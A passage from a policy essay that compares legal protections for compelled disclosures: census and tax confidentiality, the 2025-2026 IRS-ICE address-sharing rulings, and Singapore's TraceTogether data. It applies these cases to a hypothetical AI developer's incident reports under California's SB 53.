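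Tamarack has the same problem as St. Regis. Even if California had barred Cal OES from passing on the company's incident report, the attorney general could subpoena the copy on Tamarack's server. SB 53 has no clause like the 1962 amendment to protect that copy. H.R. 9477 forbids anyone to demand a report in discovery, but this may not cover a subpoena that an investigator issues before any case exists.

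The rule held up better in *Baldrige v. Shapiro* (1982). Essex County, New Jersey, and the city of Denver thought the 1980 census had undercounted their residents and wanted the bureau's address records to prove it. The county requested them under the Freedom of Information Act, and the city sought them through civil discovery. The U.S. Supreme Court refused both because section 9 gave the bureau no discretion to release raw data.

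After the attacks of September 11, 2001, the Patriot Act widened the government's access to records in terrorism investigations, and some people feared that this included census records. In 2010 the Justice Department told members of Congress that it didn't. But the act expressly let the Attorney General seek a court order for individual respondents' answers to federal education surveys in terrorism cases.

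### Tax returns after Watergate

Until 1976, a president could open tax returns to other agencies by executive order. In 1973, Richard Nixon signed orders that let the Agriculture Department inspect farmers' returns. His White House also tried to use tax information against people on its "enemies list". Congress responded with the Tax Reform Act of 1976, which rewrote section 6103 of the tax code.

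Section 6103 of the tax code makes the returns of individuals and companies confidential and forbids federal and state officials to disclose them unless the code itself authorizes it. A general power in another statute isn't enough. The long, detailed list of exceptions includes certain criminal investigations, terrorism and emergencies, court proceedings, and the search for fugitives, as Judge Edwards explains in *Centro de Trabajadores Unidos v. Bessent* (2026). Congress has added to the list, for example to help terrorism investigations after 2001.

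Officials who break section 6103 risk severe penalties, which SB 53 and the other AI laws lack. A willful disclosure is a felony punishable by up to five years in prison, and a federal employee convicted of it also loses their job. An official who looks at a return without authority can be imprisoned for up to a year, even if they tell nobody. Taxpayers can sue the government for at least $1,000 per unlawful disclosure, unless the disclosure resulted from a good-faith mistake about what the section allows.

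Prosecutors do use these penalties. Charles Littlejohn, an IRS contractor, leaked the tax records of Donald Trump and thousands of other wealthy people to journalists, and in 2024 a judge sentenced him to five years in prison. But Littlejohn acted alone and against the government's wishes. An official who discloses returns to carry out an administration's policy is much less likely to be punished, because the Justice Department decides whom to prosecute and the president can pardon anyone who is convicted.

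### The 2025 agreement with immigration authorities

In early 2025, the Trump administration wanted the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) to help it find people living in the country unlawfully. Many of them file tax returns, which list their home address. On April 7, the Treasury and the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) agreed on how Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) could request those addresses.

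The agreement relied on section 6103(i)(2), which lets the IRS give certain information to federal officials for criminal investigations unrelated to tax. The requesting agency must supply the taxpayer's name and address, the tax period, the law under which it is investigating, and why the information may be relevant. The IRS may disclose the information only to officials "personally and directly engaged" in the investigation, and they may use it only for that investigation.

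Deportation doesn't qualify because it is a civil process, so the agreement cited the crime of failing to leave the country after a final removal order. This formally satisfied the statute, but an officer who receives an address to investigate that crime can also use it to find and deport the person. When a court ruled against the policy, DHS told Reuters that it would keep using lawful tools "to locate and remove" people with final orders.

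For years the IRS had read the clause differently. Its manual stated that "Requests for addresses only are invalid", and in 1999 it said Congress would need to change section 6103 before the IRS could help the immigration service. The agency's lawyers were uneasy about the new plan. *The IRS Is Building a Vast System* (Asher-Schapiro, 2025) reports that Andrew De Mello, the IRS's top lawyer, refused a request for more than 7 million addresses because it didn't comply with the law, and lost his post two days later.

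ICE then asked for the addresses of about 1.28 million people. If each was under criminal investigation, ICE was investigating more than twelve times as many people as federal prosecutors charge with any crime in the district courts in a typical year. In August the IRS sent ICE 47,289 addresses, 3.7 percent of the number requested.

TIGTA's *The IRS Provided Addresses for Nearly 47,000 Persons* (2026), a report by the Treasury's inspector general for tax, describes a crude automated process behind that low percentage rather than careful screening. The software checked only that ICE's address field contained a five- or nine-digit number. An entry stating that the person had refused to give an address could pass if it ended in 11111. Yet when ICE supplied no taxpayer number, a period after "AVE" could stop the software from matching a valid address, and punctuation differences like this kept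 the IRS from disclosing many people's addresses.

ICE also hadn't fixed all the security weaknesses that an IRS review had found in 2023. In July 2025, it sent the IRS a plan to fix the rest, with no completion date.

### Two rulings from one appeals court

Advocacy groups, unions and a small-business association challenged the IRS-ICE information-sharing agreement in three lawsuits. The Congressional Research Service's *Updates on Litigation over the IRS-ICE Information-Sharing Agreement* (2026) sets out most of this timeline.

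| Date | Court | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| May 12, 2025 | Federal district court in Washington | Declined to block the agreement |
| November 21, 2025 | Another judge of the same court | Stopped the IRS from sharing addresses except in strict compliance with section 6103(i)(2) |
| February 5, 2026 | Federal district court in Massachusetts | Barred ICE and DHS from using the addresses they had |
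| February 24, 2026 | Appeals court in Washington | Upheld the ruling of May 2025 |
| September 8, 2026 | Appeals court in Washington | Upheld the order of November 2025 |
| October 7, 2026 | Appeals court in Boston | Heard the government's appeal against the Massachusetts order |

The appeals court's two decisions answered different questions, though they look contradictory. In February, the court considered only whether the statute allows the IRS to disclose an address when an agency asks for nothing else. Judge Edwards concluded that it plainly does. The statute bars the IRS from releasing "taxpayer return information" in response to these requests, but it excludes a taxpayer's identity, which includes the address, from that category. The IRS's earlier reading couldn't change the statute's meaning.

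That reinterpretation succeeded. Immigrants had filed returns for years while the IRS told the public that it had no authority to share their data with ICE, but the assurance turned out to have no legal force. AI developers have the same reason to be wary of relying on an agency's favorable reading of an unclear clause. If Cal OES announced that the attorney general wasn't an "appropriate" agency to receive incident reports, its next director could reverse that position.

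In September, the court reviewed what the IRS had done and found that it had probably broken the law in at least two ways. Its procedure didn't require ICE to supply the taxpayer's address. For 42,695 of the disclosures, about 90 percent, the IRS had matched a name and taxpayer number without checking the address. The procedure also didn't limit disclosure to people working on the investigation. Government lawyers had told the lower court that a single ICE employee received all the addresses. ICE had named one employee as its contact for all 1.28 million requests, according to the Congressional Hispanic Caucus's *D.C. Circuit Sides with CHC and 115 Members of Congress* (2026), a statement from lawmakers who supported the plaintiffs.

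*IRS under Trump unlawfully shared taxpayer info with immigration authorities, court rules* (Raymond, 2026) quotes Judge Cornelia Pillard's objection that the process "automates the review of millions of records without any individual review". When the government complained that the order hindered law enforcement, she replied that this was "a gripe with Congress, not the court".

The breach could be proved because section 6103 sets detailed conditions. In *Center for Taxpayer Rights v. Internal Revenue Service* (2025), the ruling that first stopped the sharing, the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia could compare each step of the procedure with a requirement in the statute. A judge asked to enforce SB 53's duty to "strongly consider" certain risks before forwarding a report would have no requirement that specific to check against.

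In February, the appeals court held that the government's own agreement was a nonbinding statement of policy, which courts can't review under the usual law for challenging agencies. In September, it held that courts could review the procedure because the IRS had departed from the agreement's requirements. If the IRS had checked every address and sent each one to a named investigator, the challengers would have had a much weaker case.

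### Where the tax case stands

As of early December 2026, the IRS may share addresses with ICE only if it follows the statute strictly. Judge Talwani's order in *Community Economic Development Center of Southeastern Massachusetts v. Bessent* (Talwani, 2026) prohibits ICE and DHS from looking at, copying or acting on the addresses they received. The order came about six months after ICE got the addresses. A ban on using them is easier to evade, and harder for outsiders to check, than an order to delete them would be.

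These orders are preliminary, and the cases continue. The government argues that the law authorizes its policy and that the challengers have no right to sue (Shaw, 2026, *Gov urges 1st Circuit to lift block on IRS-ICE data sharing*). At the October hearing in Boston, judges repeatedly suggested that the government's reading could let it target nearly anyone's returns, Law360's *1st Circ. Skeptical Of Legal Basis For IRS-ICE Data Sharing* reported. The court doesn't appear to have ruled yet.

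The appeals court in Washington also warned officials about the criminal penalties. It wrote that the IRS was "on notice twice over" about the defects in its disclosures, according to FedScoop's *Appeals court keeps block on IRS from sharing taxpayer data with ICE* (2026). The felony requires a willful disclosure, and after this warning an official who repeated the practice could hardly claim to have misunderstood the law. That claim is much more plausible for the 2025 disclosures, since the May ruling had favored the government.

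An agency that is blocked from one source of data can still look for another. TaxProf Blog (2026) describes coverage of efforts by DHS and ICE to buy taxpayer numbers from private companies. Critics consider these efforts a way around the court orders. Section 6103 restricts what the government does with tax records, and a number that someone gave to a private business may not count as a tax record.

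Other sharing may also have escaped notice. The inspector general's second report that month was TIGTA's *The IRS Cannot Readily Identify All Federal Tax Information Data-Sharing Agreements* (2026). If the IRS can't identify all the recipients, nobody can check whether they are all following the rules.

### TraceTogether

Singapore's government launched the TraceTogether app in March 2020 to find people who had been near someone with COVID-19. Phones running the app, and later small plastic tokens, exchanged coded Bluetooth signals with other devices nearby. Each device kept its own record of these exchanges for 25 days, and the health ministry collected it only if the owner tested positive.

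Many people worried about surveillance. In June 2020, Vivian Balakrishnan, the minister in charge of TraceTogether, said that the data was "purely for contact tracing. Period." The program's website gave a similar assurance. By the end of the year, more than 70 percent of residents had joined. Officials had announced that people would eventually need TraceTogether to enter many public places, so some may have joined without believing the promise.

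On January 4, 2021, a member of parliament asked whether police could use the data. Desmond Tan, a junior home affairs minister, said they could, because the Criminal Procedure Code lets police order anyone to produce data for a criminal investigation. Police had already used the power in a murder case. Balakrishnan told parliament the next day that he hadn't thought of the code when he gave his assurance, and he later took responsibility for the mistake.

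The promise had never been law, so no official needed to repeal or reinterpret anything. A general police power had applied to the data from the time it was first recorded. Balakrishnan's account may well be true, which makes the case more worrying for drafters, because it shows that a minister can sincerely overlook a statute that police officers know well.

Singapore's Parliament passed a law on February 2 that limited police use of contact-tracing data to seven categories of serious crime, including murder, terrorism, kidnapping, rape and the worst drug offenses. The law overrides other statutes, so police can no longer use the Criminal Procedure Code to get the data for a lesser crime. An official who misuses the data faces a fine of up to 20,000 Singapore dollars, up to two years in prison, or both. The law also required the government to delete the data when it no longer needed the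 program. In early 2023 the health ministry said it had deleted all the data except those from the murder case.

The new law gave people less protection than Balakrishnan had promised but more than they had legally had before. Ministers argued that it would be wrong to keep police from evidence that could solve a murder or save a kidnapped child. This is a strong argument for an exception, but they could have made it in June 2020, when people were still deciding whether to join. After the disclosure, a few hundred users asked the government to delete their data, while several hundred thousand people signed up that month. The broken promise therefore did little visible damage to participation, although refusing to join was becoming impractical by then.

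In May 2020, within weeks of launching its contact-tracing app, Australia passed a law that barred police from using the data at all, with up to five years in prison for misuse. Germany also had a legal ban, but officials broke it. In late 2021, police in Mainz investigating a man's fatal fall outside a restaurant obtained the details of 21 other guests from Luca, a check-in app. The local health office had requested the data as if there had been an infection. Journalists revealed this in January 2022, and prosecutors apologized.

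### How the failures came to light

| What officials did | Route | Who revealed it | How long it took |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gave the Secret Service 79 names from the census | Repeal, by a temporary law | Historians | 64 years |
| Demanded St. Regis's copies of its census forms | General power | Nobody needed to, since the FTC asked the company | No delay |
| Accepted requests for addresses alone | Reinterpretation | Reporters | They had the story before the agencies signed |
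| Sent ICE addresses without proper requests | Breach | Plaintiffs and the inspector general | A few months |
| Made TraceTogether data available to police | General power | A minister answering a question | Seven months after the assurance |
| Obtained restaurant guests' details from Luca | Breach | Reporters | Under two months |

Nearly all these discoveries involved someone outside the agency that wanted the data. In the tax case, the inspector general raised concerns about the addresses in November and December 2025. The IRS then reviewed its disclosures by hand, told DHS about the problem in January, and admitted it to the courts in February. The IRS might never have looked if an auditor with access to the records hadn't pressed it.

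Early discovery didn't always help. Reporters exposed the address-only plan before it began, but the appeals court accepted the new reading, which will probably stand unless a later ruling rejects it or Congress amends the clause. The historians' discovery came too late for most of the people on the list. Companies did best, because Congress closed the gap in the census law ten months after St. Regis lost.

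### How company filings differ

Misuse of a company's filing would probably be much harder to detect than the IRS's disclosures. Two departments signed an agreement to share addresses, and engineers built a system to match millions of records. Someone gave the system's blueprint to ProPublica. An official could forward Tamarack's report in one email, which reporters and auditors would be less likely to notice because it would look like ordinary business.

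If Tamarack did find out, it would be in a stronger position than most taxpayers. It could immediately hire lawyers and sue in its own name, while the groups in the tax cases first had to show that at least one of their members was in danger. It also has more influence with legislators, whereas Japanese Americans had to wait until 1988 for Congress to apologize for the camps and pay compensation.

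The public also has a better claim to see officials act on Tamarack's report. The IRS collects people's addresses to collect tax, which has nothing to do with deporting them. Tamarack reports a safety failure under a safety law, and an attorney general who penalizes the company for skipping its log reviews is enforcing the same law. Someone could reasonably condemn the sharing of tax records and still want enforcers to read incident reports. The tax case is a much better warning about officials using the reports for unrelated purposes, as a procurement officer or an intelligence agency might.

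Unlike people, companies can't invoke the Fifth Amendment privilege against self-incrimination. A legislature that wants to limit how officials use a company's compelled report must therefore write that limit into law, and a later legislature can remove it.

Some company filings contain personal records too. Suppose Tamarack's investigation lists everyone who had access to the unreleased model, including a dozen engineers on work visas. After the June directive that barred non-U.S. citizens from Mythos and Fable, immigration or security officials might well want that list. H.R. 9477 would forbid officials to use it to regulate Tamarack, but wouldn't protect the engineers. The company can protect the engineers by leaving out their names, unless the government has a specific reason to ask for them.
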